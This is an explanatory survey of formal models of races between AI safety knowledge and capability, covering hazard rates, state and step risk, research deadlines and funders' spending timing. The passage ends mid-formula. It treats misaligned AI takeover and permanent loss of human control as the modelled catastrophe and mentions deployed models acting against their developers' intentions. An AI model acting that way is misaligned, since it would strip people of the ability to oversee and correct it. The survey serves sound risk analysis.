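# Formal Models of Races Between AI Safety Progress and AI Capability Progress

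## The parts of a race model: capability, safety knowledge and risk

Formal models of AI races use equations to describe two quantities that grow at different rates, capability (how much AI systems can do) and safety knowledge (how much people know about making them safe). The more capability exceeds safety knowledge, the higher the risk of a catastrophe, which in many of the models means a permanent loss of human control over AI. Economists wrote most of these models, drawing on older theory about patent races, economic growth and environmental disasters.

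Race models are meant to estimate whether, and by how much, extra safety research or extra time would lower the chance of catastrophe. A foundation needs this estimate to decide whether to double its spending on safety research, and a government needs it to weigh the 2026 proposals to slow AI development. One such proposal, reported in Axios' *First look* (2026), is a plan by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, to delay superintelligence to 2040. To produce the estimate, a model needs four parts: capability, safety knowledge, a hazard rate that expresses the danger as a function of both, and a rule for who chooses what.

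### Capability and safety knowledge

Capability is how much an AI system can do. Models usually track the best existing system, the frontier, and describe it with a single number that never falls. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) uses an index that runs from 0, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to 1, an AI that beats top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) puts no upper limit on the number. In that model, each of two firms picks a speed between zero (a pause) and one (full speed). A firm's capability is the running total of its past speeds, and the frontier is the higher of the two totals.

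Modellers know that real capability has many dimensions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) contains perhaps the simplest model of this kind, argues that the reasoning still applies with many dimensions, because the aim is still to stay out of the unsafe regions. That seems right, but it gives less support to a model's numbers. A capability index has no natural unit, so a claim that three quarters of the danger lies in the upper half of the scale depends on how the modeller drew the scale.

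Safety knowledge is the stock of methods that lower the risk from AI of a given capability: methods for giving a model the goals its developers intend, seeing what happens inside it, and testing it. Treating this knowledge as a stock means that what researchers learn now also protects against every later and stronger model, so earlier work reduces the risk from more models. Whether methods do carry over to stronger models is an empirical question, and a cautious modeller can let old knowledge lose value as capability rises.

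The stock is harder to measure. Gan defines its size by its effect, so that adding ln 2 (about 0.69) to the stock halves the danger from AI of a given capability, at a given pace of development. Safety productivity is then how much a unit of safety research lowers the hazard rate. Gan points out that nobody has measured safety productivity in these units, so any figure for it is either assumed or derived by fitting the model to somebody's judgment about risk.

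### The hazard rate

The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that none has happened yet. Medical statisticians use the same concept. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) explains it with data on cancer patients. The hazard at a given time is the rate of deaths or relapses among patients who have reached that time without one.

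Adding up the hazard rate over time gives the cumulative hazard, H. The probability of getting through the whole period without a catastrophe is e^(−H), so the probability of a catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H).

A hazard of 0.01 a month that lasts a year gives a cumulative hazard H of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−0.12), which is about 0.113, or 11 percent. This is slightly less than 12 percent because this kind of catastrophe can happen only once, so each month's hazard applies only if the world survived the months before it. The formula can also be used to find H from a probability. If the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent, then e^(−H) = 0.25, so H = ln 4, or about 1.39.

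Unlike a probability, H can exceed 1. Clark and colleagues suggest reading it as the number of events one would expect if the event could repeat.

The probability of catastrophe does not fall in proportion to the cumulative hazard, which matters when comparing claims about policies. Suppose a measure halves the cumulative hazard. If the hazard starts at 1.39, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 50 percent, a drop of 25 percentage points, or one third. If it starts at 0.12, the probability falls from about 11 to about 6 percent, which is nearly a halving but a drop of less than 6 points. "Halves the risk" could describe either case, so readers have to check whether the author means the hazard or the probability.

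The 75 percent figure appears repeatedly in papers from 2026. It comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which AI develops at full speed from automated software engineering to top-expert performance over 18 months. Gan uses it as an input to a scenario and warns that it is a judgment, not an estimate. Gan also cites much lower figures from the forecasting group Samotsvety, which put the chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25 percent (a cumulative hazard of about 0.29), and from surveys of AI researchers, with medians of 5 to 10 percent (0.05 to 0.11). These figures cover different periods and somewhat different events, so they are not directly comparable.

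A modeller must also choose the period over which to add up the hazard. Gan's baseline adds it up only until AI reaches top-expert performance, on the assumption that the danger ends there, for instance because an AI still under control at that point can help align its successors. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) adds it up over the whole future. The two totals are therefore not comparable, even if both models start from the same hazard rate today.

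"Hazard" has another meaning in safety engineering, where it is a source of danger, such as toxic material in a chemical plant. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) uses the word that way for AI. A hazard in that sense has no units of time, so the formula above can't convert it into a probability.

### State risk and step risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the distinction between state risk and step risk in his book *Superintelligence*. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid collision, which, without any means of deflection, is more likely to happen by 2030 than by 2029. Step risk builds up with each advance to a higher level of technology, and the same entry describes the development of advanced AI as perhaps the clearest example. Some authors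 prefer Toby Ord's term "transition risk" for step risk, as Binder notes in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*.

AI can also carry both kinds at once. A model in use has fresh opportunities every month to act against its developers' intentions, which is state risk. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, is a step. Gan puts both into one expression for the hazard rate:

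hazard rate = [h(F) + k(F) × (speed at which F rises)] × e^(−S).

Here F is capability and S is the stock of safety knowledge. The term h(F) is the state risk per month of operating AI of capability F, and k(F) is the step risk per unit of capability gained. Safety knowledge reduces both risks by the same proportion.

Suppose that safety knowledge stays fixed, that operating AI at some level carries a hazard of 0.01 a month, and that advancing to the next level carries a hazard of 0.05 in total. If the world spends 12 months at the first level before advancing, the cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, a catastrophe probability of about 16 percent. If it spends 24 months there instead, the cumulative hazard is 0.24 + 0.05 = 0.29, a probability of about 25 percent. Slowing down adds twelve months of state risk and leaves the step risk unchanged. During a complete pause, no steps occur,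 but state risk continues to accumulate, and the world still faces the step risk if development resumes.

Delay looks purely harmful in this case only because safety knowledge did not grow. If S grows during the extra months, both terms shrink. Much of the disagreement about the value of time is about whether that gain outweighs the longer exposure.

Another common assumption is that step risk does not depend on speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that this requires each experiment with a new technology to carry the same risk no matter how many others are under way. If running more experiments at once makes each one more dangerous, slowing down also lowers step risk.

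Modellers disagree about how to classify AI. The EA Forum entry treats it as mainly a step risk. Fudenberg and Koh treat it as entirely a state risk, so in their model, once capability is ahead of safety, AI stays dangerous even while both firms pause. Gan assumes that at full speed half of the hazard is state risk and half is step risk. None of these classifications is based on measurement. The classification is one of the first things to check when two models differ on whether a pause helps.

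### Who chooses, and what

A hazard rate gives the danger along a given path of development, but a model also needs a rule that determines the path. In the simplest version in Trammell and Aschenbrenner, technology follows a fixed course that nobody chooses. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a regulator commits to a rule for how a laboratory divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. A companion paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), lets each laboratory set its own share for capability research and compares the outcome with that under a single share that binds them all.

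Models with several developers usually predict their choices by finding an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing only its own. Fudenberg and Koh use a stricter version, in which this condition must hold after every possible history of play, including histories in which a developer has already departed from the plan. An equilibrium is a prediction about self-interested behaviour, not a recommendation. Every developer may prefer another outcome that none of them can reach by acting alone. The same game can also have more than one equilibrium.

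The choice may also concern direction instead of speed. Differential technological development means advancing protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces the term to *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). In biology, an example would be supporting vaccine research while discouraging technologies that make it easier to engineer pathogens. In AI, one version that a modeller can quantify is moving computing power from capability research to safety research, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) describes it in those terms. A model that combines dangerous and protective technologies in a single "technology" variable cannot represent such a policy.

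### The choices a modeller faces

A modeller first decides whether safety has a threshold or comes in degrees. Carlsmith uses a threshold. A developer has a "safety range", the most powerful AI it can develop and deploy safely, and must keep its capability frontier inside that range. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) restates this as a strict condition, with deployment safe if and only if the range lies above the frontier. A threshold model is naturally used to ask whether safety work is ahead or behind. Carlsmith concedes that safe deployment is not really a yes-or-no matter, but replies that one can set the threshold at any standard, such as a given probability of failure. When safety comes in degrees, as in Gan's formula, more safety knowledge always lowers the hazard but never eliminates it, so one can ask how much the next unit of research reduces the danger. Fudenberg and Koh combine the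 two approaches. Their hazard is zero while the frontier is at or below the safety threshold. Above the threshold, the hazard depends on how far the frontier exceeds it, and it may jump as the frontier crosses.

The next part is the deadline, the date by which safety work must be done. In some models it is set externally, usually by the arrival of AI with a stated capability, and the question is how much safety work is finished by then. In others, someone chooses the date. Binder's model and a working paper by Bostrom (2026) both address when to launch a system that becomes safer while its launch is delayed. Gan's model falls between these two types, since a regulator can delay each stage of development, but only by a limited number of months.

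That limit exists because a rival might catch up, so a modeler must also choose how many decision-makers to include. A model with one decision-maker can show the best policy, while a model with rivals can show what developers will do if each pursues its own interests. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), for example, derives the division of resources between speed and safety from the equilibrium among competing developers. A fixed deadline is a simple substitute for a rival, but it leaves out how the rival responds to the leader. If the leader slows down, a rival might slow down too, or it might speed up.

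The remaining choice is whether safety and capability progress independently. They do in Fudenberg and Koh, where the safety threshold advances at a constant rate whatever the firms decide. There are at least three ways to link them. Both kinds of research may compete for the same computing power, as in Gan's papers. Safety research may need capable AI as a tool or an object of study. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use the systems at each level before stronger ones replace them. Safety research may also make AI more capable, which is why Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to judge their work by the balance between safety and general capabilities, not by the safety gain alone.

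Few models take the harder option at every modelling choice. Fudenberg and Koh let rivals respond to each other but hold the pace of safety progress fixed. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* lets safety research draw on shared computing power but includes no active rival. The main kinds of model differ in what they leave out, and which omissions are reasonable depends on the question.

| Kind of model | What it takes as given | Question it answers |
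|---|---|---|
| Fixed deadline | When advanced AI arrives | How much is extra safety work worth if it must finish in time? |
| Growth | How danger depends on the level of technology | Does faster technological growth raise or lower total risk? |
| Spending | The benefits of AI and the cost of safety | How much should a society pay for safety, and how much risk should it accept? |
| Launch timing | How fast a system becomes safer while it waits | When should its developers deploy it? |
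| Allocation | A laboratory's total computing power | How should the laboratory divide it between capability, safety and customers? |
| Rivalry | What each developer gains from being ahead | Will developers race or hold back, and does cheaper safety change that? |
| Linked progress | How work on one side moves the other | When does research that advances both safety and capability lower risk? |

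## Safety research that must finish before advanced AI arrives

In the simplest race model, making advanced AI safe takes a fixed amount of research, R, and nobody knows how much. Researchers accumulate a stock of safety research, S, and advanced AI arrives at an uncertain date, T. If the stock has reached R by then, the arrival goes well. If it has not, catastrophe follows. So

probability of success = probability that S(T) ≥ R.

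Gan defines the stock of knowledge by its effect on the hazard, whereas S here measures work done, for instance in researcher-years. This model has no hazard rate because all of the danger falls on the day AI arrives. The value of more research or more time therefore depends on one's beliefs about R and on how quickly S grows.

### Why unknown difficulty gives logarithmic returns

Nobody has made an advanced AI safe before, so we can't estimate R from records of similar tasks. Owen Cotton-Barratt considered such problems in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He proposed a rough rule that someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of R should give no more than about a 30 percent chance that it lies between X and 10X, for any X. For such cases he suggested a log-uniform distribution, which gives every factor of ten within the plausible range the same probability.

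Suppose that R lies somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000,000 units of research. That range spans four factors of ten, so each gets 25 percent, which passes the test. The chance that a stock S is enough equals the share of the logarithmic scale that it has covered:

P(S ≥ R) = ln(S / 1,000) / ln(10,000,000 / 1,000) = ln(S / 1,000) / 9.21.

A stock of 100,000 units of research gives a 50 percent chance of success. Doubling the stock adds ln 2 / 9.21, or about 7.5 percentage points, from any starting point within the range. Increasing it by 10 percent adds ln 1.1 / 9.21, or about 1 point. One more unit adds 1 / (9.21 × S), where S is the current stock, so each unit adds half as much once the stock has doubled.

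The range is only an example, and only its width affects the result. A doubling would add about 3.8 points if R could span eight factors of ten, and 15 points if it could span only two.

These figures describe beliefs held before the work began. Research that has not yet succeeded is evidence that the problem is hard. If 100,000 units of research have not produced a solution, R must lie in the upper two factors of ten of its range, and the next doubling adds 15 points instead of 7.5. Cotton-Barratt applies this correction only if researchers would recognise a solution; otherwise the figure stays at 7.5. It is doubtful that AI safety researchers would recognise one, because a method that works on today's models may not work on much stronger ones.

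The flat distribution is an approximation, and Cotton-Barratt describes cases where it fails. If one part of the task will certainly take 1,000 units of effort, the probability may cluster just above 1,000. If a slow but reliable method would solve the problem in 100,000 units, the probability spikes there, and research that stops just short of that total is worth little. Cotton-Barratt later considered a whole research field with many separate problems. If their difficulties are spread evenly over a logarithmic scale, each doubling of effort solves about the same number of them, so the actual returns are logarithmic as well as the expected returns.

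### How much effort a delay is worth

More time and more effort both enlarge the final stock, so the model gives an exchange rate between them. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that effort grows continuously at 25 percent a year from a current rate E, and that research starts from nothing today. After T years the stock is

S(T) = E × (e^(0.25T) − 1) / 0.25.

With five years left, six more months multiply the final stock by (e^1.375 − 1) / (e^1.25 − 1), or about 1.19. With one year left, they multiply it by (e^0.375 − 1) / (e^0.25 − 1), or about 1.60. The extra months come at the end, when effort is highest, and they increase the stock by a larger proportion when there is less other research.

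Some safety research already exists, however. If effort has always grown at the same rate, the current stock of research equals four years of work at today's pace, and extending the deadline by six months adds 13 percent to the final stock, whether the deadline is one year away or five.

| Effect of six more months (illustration) | Five years left | One year left |
|---|---|---|
| Final stock, if research starts today | +19% | +60% |
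| Chance of success, if research starts today | +1.9 points | +5.1 points |
| Final stock, if effort has always grown at this rate | +13% | +13% |
| Chance of success, if effort has always grown at this rate | +1.4 points | +1.4 points |
| Extra effort over the whole period that would do as much | 19% | 60% |

The last row holds in both cases because earlier research dilutes the benefit of time and of effort equally. The exchange rate between them therefore depends on fewer assumptions than the value of either. A modeller needs only the growth rate and the deadline to claim that a late delay is equivalent to a year of 60 percent more effort. To claim that the delay is worth 5 points, the modeller has to argue that past research contributes almost nothing to the final problem.

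Delay looks attractive here partly because the model contains no state risk.

### Which arrival date to prepare for

When T is uncertain, the probability of success is an average over the possible dates. Doubling the stock at every date still adds 7.5 points, provided the stock stays within the range. But a fixed amount of work done now adds more when the stock is small, because it makes up a larger share of the total. An extra 1,000 units add about 1 point if AI arrives when the stock is 10,000, and about 0.1 point if it arrives when the stock is 100,000. More of today's work should therefore go to the early scenario if it is more than a tenth as likely as the late one.

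Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, used colleagues' estimates to compare the value of work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with that of work aimed at AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. By their median answers, the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, work done now was 1.5 times as relevant to the early scenario as to the late one, and the late problem would receive ten times as much work in total. Multiplying these gives 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so a unit of work on the early problem was worth about three times as much as a unit on the late one.

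Cotton-Barratt then tried the opposite assumption about growth. If work attracts more work, so that a 1 percent boost today leaves the field 1 percent larger for good, the value of extra work depends on how much people have already done on each problem, and the date no longer matters. The median estimate was that three times as much had been done on the late problem. Work on the early problem is then 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on the late one, which makes late work about 50 percent more valuable. He expected the truth to lie between the two models. The inputs came from between five and eight people, who disagreed widely. Their estimates of the ratio of total work ranged from 1.4 to 30, and at 1.4 work on the late problem is more valuable under the first model too.

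The relevance factor comes from Ord's argument in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). Ord argued that people see distant threats poorly, so research done decades ahead may address the wrong risk. It may also duplicate what others would have done anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done that early had less than a tenth of the value it would have later. He considered early work more useful for choosing a better direction, building skills, and recruiting people who will recruit others. He also noted that some research requires a long sequence of steps, which is a reason to start sooner, though he was least sure of this point. He advised putting growth and direction first and leaving most direct research for later decades. This advice relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and it becomes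 weaker as the expected date approaches.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note from the research organisation Forethought, compares scenarios in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, setting aside how likely each is. Unlike the simple model, it includes the value of the future if AI does not take over. The note puts this value 30 to 50 percent higher in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, mainly because a rapid early transition is more likely to concentrate power in a few hands. On these figures, cutting takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

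Forethought thinks experienced researchers who can start at once may well clear that bar, but funders probably do not. Money can grow until it is spent. If advanced AI arrives by 2027, the shortage will probably be of people who can do the work, and there will be little time to train them.

### How fast a funder should spend

A foundation faces the same question about money, since it can invest what it doesn't spend on safety this year and spend it later. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) gives the most detailed answer. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly human abilities in every area. The paper models one funder who controls all the money that a community of donors has set aside for AI risk, and who wants only to maximise the chance that AGI goes well.

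The funder buys research and influence. Research is the knowledge needed to make AGI safe if one had full control over the system. Influence is control over how developers build it, through personal connections or policy. Both have diminishing returns within each year. Cook and Corlouer guess that doubling a year's spending yields about 23 percent more research or about 15 percent more influence. Research loses only about 3 percent of its value a year. Influence has a half-life of under three years and becomes more expensive as others compete for it.

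Together the two stocks determine how prepared the world is. If AGI arrives in year t, the chance of success is an S-shaped function of preparedness:

Q(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l × (preparedness − S₀))),

where S₀ is the preparedness that gives even odds and l sets the steepness. The funder maximises the average of Q(t) over the possible arrival dates, with later years discounted at 2 percent a year, mostly to allow for other catastrophes.

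They estimated that the community was spending at most 3 percent of its capital a year in 2022, and concluded that it should spend at least 5 percent and in some cases up to 35 percent. The table gives the best annual spending rate, averaged over 2022 to 2030. The figures in brackets show the improvement in the discounted chance of success over spending a steady 4 percent a year, split equally between research and influence. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean that the chance of success would have been 25, 10 or 4 percent if AGI had arrived in 2022.

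| Median arrival date | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 25% (+38%) | 30% (+39%) | 35% (+12%) |
| 2040 | 18% (+18%) | 12% (+15%) | 8% (+6%) |
| 2050 | 15% (+12%) | 10% (+12%) | 5–6.5% (+2%) |

The improvements are relative, so a 15 percent improvement on a 30 percent chance adds less than 5 percentage points. A harder problem calls for faster spending if the median arrival date is 2030, but slower spending if it is 2040 or 2050. The S-shaped curve probably explains this. Far below the steep part of the curve, a little more preparedness achieves almost nothing, so a funder with enough time does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part, while a funder without that time has to try to reach it immediately.

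In their results, the S-shaped curve gives roughly logarithmic returns around the assumed budget and flattens out at very small budgets. At the assumed budget, the discounted chance of success is 32%. Ten percent more money adds 1.5 percentage points, and ten times as much adds 35. Cutting the budget to a tenth lowers the chance by about 22 points, but cutting it further to a hundredth lowers it by only another 5.

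Cook and Corlouer also considered a late warning, a period just before AGI when the funder knows AGI is coming. The discounted chance of success rises by 36 percent if the funder can spend 10 percent of the money in the last six months, and by 56 percent if it can spend 20 percent in the last year. Surprisingly, the prospect of a warning also makes it best to spend faster beforehand.

The sizes of these effects are unreliable because the comparison between spending before and after the warning depends on the unit of money. The equations raise research spending to the power 0.3 before the warning and 0.05 after it, so counting in dollars instead of millions of dollars multiplies the apparent productivity of earlier spending, relative to later spending, by about 32. The rates in the table assume no warning, so they are unaffected.

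Michael Dickens built a simpler model in which the best spending rate never exceeds 5 percent a year. The amount of safety research required and the date of AGI each follow a log-normal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The donor decides once a decade how much to spend. If the median arrival date is around 2050, as surveys of the time suggested, spending peaks at about 3 percent a year. If the median is only a decade away, the donor spends 5 percent a year in the first decade and 1 to 2 percent a year after that if AGI still hasn't come. If the median is a century away, the donor spends nothing for 50 years.

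Most of the gap between the two models comes from how they value leftover money. Dickens's donor saves some money because it still has value after AGI arrives safely, whereas Cook and Corlouer's model treats leftover money as worthless. When an earlier draft of Dickens's model made the same assumption, the donor spent a much larger share each decade, sometimes everything. Cook and Corlouer's funder also has a reason to spend early because influence fades and becomes more expensive over time. Dickens's model includes neither effect.

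The disagreement also narrows when Cook and Corlouer allow for uncertainty about nearly all of their inputs at once. The best constant spending rate is then 4 to 6 percent a year, and the best simple two-stage plan spends about 8 percent a year until 2030 and 6 percent afterwards. A funder's choice between the models depends mainly on whether its money will still do good after AGI arrives. If it won't, spending down the fund is right, as long as there are good projects to support.

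The inputs of both models are out of date. Cook and Corlouer assumed that about $4 billion was available for AI risk, based on community wealth of $32 billion. More than half of that wealth was the fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt weeks after they published. They also assumed that the capital was growing by 20 percent a year, and their short-timeline case put the median arrival date of advanced AI at 2030. Anyone using the model today would have to update these figures, which would change the spending rates it recommends.

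The model also assumes that money can buy research at any scale, though with diminishing returns. If Forethought is right that people will be scarcer than money when AGI is close, the 35 percent rate means spending fastest in the scenario where money buys the least research. Diminishing returns also make extra time more attractive relative to extra spending. Under Cook and Corlouer's guess about returns to research spending, matching six more months takes 77 percent more annual spending over five years, or nearly five times the spending over one year.

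### How productive research must be to meet a deadline

Gan asks how productive safety research has to be for enough of it to finish in time. In Gan's scenario, a regulator promises that the monthly hazard will never exceed about 0.049 and that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late. Full-speed development takes 18 months, so with the maximum delay, safety research has at most 30 months.

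Without any safety knowledge, the state risk of the final model is about 57 times the ceiling. The stock must therefore reach ln 57, or about 4.05, which is 5.8 halvings of the hazard. With all of the laboratory's computing power on safety, and at the productivity Gan fitted, one halving takes 2.9 months. The minimum is

ln 57 / (0.236 per month) = 17.2 months.

That fits within 30 months, but the time needed is inversely proportional to productivity. If productivity is below 17.2 / 30, or 0.57, of the fitted value, the regulator cannot keep both promises under any policy. If the regulator allowed no delay, the limit would be 0.95 of the fitted value, so the plan's margin for error comes from the 12 extra months. Halving the ceiling requires halving the hazard once more, which adds only 2.9 months.

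The 0.57 figure is a necessary condition, but a lenient one, because it assumes a laboratory puts all of its computing power into safety, and such a laboratory would never finish developing the AI. Gan finds a workable policy at 0.69. Both figures are multiples of the fitted productivity, which Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's judgment that outside risk limits would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. Gan treated those limits as equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start.

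### Where deadline models go wrong

Under Cotton-Barratt's threshold, R is the same whatever kind of AI arrives. But the kind of AI probably depends on when it arrives. Forethought notes that AI arriving soon would probably learn from human writing, as current models do, which may make it easier to give it human values. That would make R smaller for early dates. Forethought also expects capability to rise faster after an early arrival, which would make R larger.

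If returns are logarithmic and R is ten times smaller in the early scenario, the chance of success there is 25 percentage points higher, but doubling the research still adds 7.5 points. The difference in R matters more if old research stops being useful. Cook and Corlouer guessed that only 1 to 30 percent of research on the language models of 2022 would still help if AGI came in 2050. In a model with a single threshold, research that falls just short of R has no value.

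Another simplification is to assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output. Some research is sequential and gains little from extra people. In Gan's scenario, giving safety research 20 times its usual share of computing power makes knowledge grow only 2.7 times as fast. Where extra effort yields such diminishing returns, the exchange rate in the earlier table understates the value of time, because the rate is calculated as if 19 percent more effort produced 19 percent more results.

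The most consequential assumption may be that safety work does not affect when AI arrives. Cook and Corlouer accept that spending on AI risk could draw attention to AI and speed up investment in it. In the illustration above, 10 percent more safety effort over five years gains nothing if it also brings AI forward by about three months. With one year left, one month is enough to cancel the gain. Safety work could also delay AI. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the funder can buy influence but cannot use it to delay AGI, although laws that slow development are an obvious use for it. They doubted that anyone could delay an early arrival by enough to change their results. A six-month delay is small by the standard of their forecasts, but with one year left it is worth as much as a 60 percent increase in safety effort.

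The arrival date of advanced AI can also be determined within the model. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models two rivals who each choose when to deploy AGI. They deploy earlier than would be best for everyone, and the loss from deploying early shrinks as safety research nears completion. In this model, a funder can't estimate the value of extra safety research without considering how the rivals would respond to it.

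## Choosing between a safety threshold and degrees of safety

The deadline model treats safety as a threshold: AI is safe once safety research reaches a required amount R, which is unknown. A modeller can instead treat R as known, let each unit of safety knowledge scale down the hazard, or make the requirement rise with capability. This choice largely determines the value of another unit of research, even before the modeller chooses any numbers.

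### Known and unknown pass marks

If everyone knew R, the probability of success with a research stock S would be

P(success) = 1 if S ≥ R, and 0 if S < R.

In a threshold model, safety research changes the outcome only if the total reaches R, the amount needed to complete the task, and research beyond R adds nothing. Nobody claims to know R, but people use this model informally when they ask whether researchers will "solve alignment" by some date.

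If R is uncertain, P(success) is the probability that R ≤ S, and one more unit of research raises it by the probability that this unit completes the task. The returns to research therefore depend on the modeller's beliefs about how difficult the task is. They are logarithmic if the modeller spreads those beliefs evenly over a logarithmic scale. If the beliefs cluster around one value, P(success) follows an S-shaped curve, and additional research helps most when S is near that value and little when S is far above or below it.

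Carlsmith (2025), in *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, describes the same structure in words. The technical facts that make alignment easy or hard form a "problem profile", which nobody controls. The overall chance of success is the average of the chances of success on each profile, weighted by how likely each profile is. Carlsmith concludes that people should try to raise this overall chance instead of insisting on safety in the worst case. Someone who accepts only provably safe AI may neglect less demanding methods that would work if the problem is easier than the worst case.

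An S-shaped curve also results if research multiplies the odds of success. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue about secure software from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, gives an example. Good advice improves a hopeless project's odds fivefold, from 1,000,000:1 against to 200,000:1 against. That adds 0.0004 percentage points to the chance of success, while the same improvement would raise a 15 percent chance to 47 percent. The return to a little more research is proportional to P × (1 − P), where P is the current chance of success, so it is greatest at even odds. MIRI offers the example's odds as an illustration, without evidence that AI projects face similar ones.

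Even when safety is defined as yes-or-no, more time can bring gradual benefits. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a technology that is either good or bad. In the main model, this can't be changed, so waiting helps only because people learn more about the technology. In an extension, a bad technology can turn good as people find ways to reduce its harms. The rate at which this happens may be lower if the technology has already spread widely. For example, if the rate were 5 percent a month, a bad technology would have a 45 percent chance of turning good within one year and a 70 percent chance within two.

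### Degrees of safety

In the graded form that Gan uses, safety knowledge scales the hazard down. If the cumulative hazard would be H₀ without any safety knowledge, and the stock S stays constant over the period, then

H = H₀ × e^(−S).

Each halving of the hazard H takes the same amount of knowledge and removes less hazard than the one before. But when H is large, halving it barely lowers the probability of catastrophe, 1 − e^(−H). Further halvings lower the probability by increasing amounts until H is near 1, and then by decreasing amounts.

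Halving the cumulative hazard takes the square root of the chance of survival, so the number of percentage points each halving removes depends on the starting probability. The AI Futures Project's 75 percent corresponds to a cumulative hazard of ln 4, or 1.39. Three halvings lower the probability to 50, 29 and 16 percent, removing 25, 21 and 13 percentage points. If the probability starts at 99.6 percent, a cumulative hazard of 5.55, the first halving removes only about 6 points, the second 19 and the third 25, as the chance of survival rises from 1/256 to 1/16, then to 1/4 and 1/2.

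Graded safety therefore also gives small returns when the danger is very high. Halving a cumulative hazard H of 5.55 lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99.6 to 94 percent. The return to a little more knowledge is H × e^(−H) per unit, which is greatest at H = 1, where the probability of catastrophe is 63 percent.

In one of Gan's simulations, the benefit of a safety policy depends on the risk of catastrophe at full speed. The policy moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early in development. It lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the risk at full speed is lower. These are reductions of 24 and 11 percentage points, although in both cases the policy removes slightly less than half of the cumulative hazard.

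In the graded form, the chance of survival also follows an S-shaped curve as S increases. An unknown threshold R gives exactly the same curve if beliefs about R follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell curve with a longer upper tail. So a forecast of the risk at one date can't show which form is right.

A safety threshold and a constant hazard can imply the same risk in the first year but different risks afterwards. Suppose that unsafe AI would cause a catastrophe within a year, and that both models put the first-year risk at 50 percent. Under a safety threshold, a year without catastrophe proves that the research was sufficient for AI of that capability, so the second year carries no risk. Under a constant hazard, the second year carries another 50 percent risk, so the chance of surviving both years is 25 percent.

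### A threshold that rises with capability

A fixed pass mark suits a single decisive system, but developers build a series of stronger ones. Carlsmith's picture allows for this, because a developer's safety range has to keep up with its capability frontier. If X is the top of the safety range and F is the frontier, development is safe if and only if

X(t) ≥ F(t) at every date t.

Suppose the top of the safety range, X, is now 6 units above the capability frontier, F, and that F rises by 3 units a month while X rises by 2. The frontier leaves the safety range after six months. A single discovery that raises X by 1 unit delays this by one month. Speeding up safety progress from 2 units a month to 2.5 delays it by six months. Speeding up safety progress to 3 units a month, or slowing capability progress to 2, prevents it. The closer the two speeds are, the longer the delay from a small increase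 in safety speed or a small decrease in capability speed.

Carlsmith thinks safety progress is not enough without risk evaluation and capability restraint. Risk evaluation means tracking the safety range and the capability frontier and forecasting where further development will put them. Capability restraint means pausing or steering development to keep it inside the safety range. He compares this to exploring a dark cave with patches of toxic slime. Safety progress is a lamp that melts the slime, risk evaluation is a flashlight that reveals it, and capability restraint is the ability to stand still until the way is clear.

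Formal models can easily leave out risk evaluation. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model observe the safety threshold exactly, so better measurement would not help them. If a developer could measure the safety range only to within 2 units, it would have to stop 2 units early to be certain of staying inside the range, so perfect measurement would help it as much as 2 units of safety progress. But as *Against racing to AGI* points out, evaluation is much less useful if nobody can stop a development it shows to be unsafe.

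Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* restates the moving threshold as a test at each stage, which humanity fails if it lacks the time to make the next stage's AI safe. With ten stages and an independent 95 percent chance of success at each, the chance of passing all ten is about 60 percent, so a long series of pass-or-fail tests behaves much like a graded hazard. If the same weakness would cause failure at every stage, passing the early tests is good evidence about the later ones, and the overall chance is closer to 95 percent.

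A modeller can also turn a graded model into a moving threshold by choosing a tolerable hazard rate, c. In Gan's notation, the state risk h(F) × e^(−S) stays within c if

S ≥ ln(h(F) / c),

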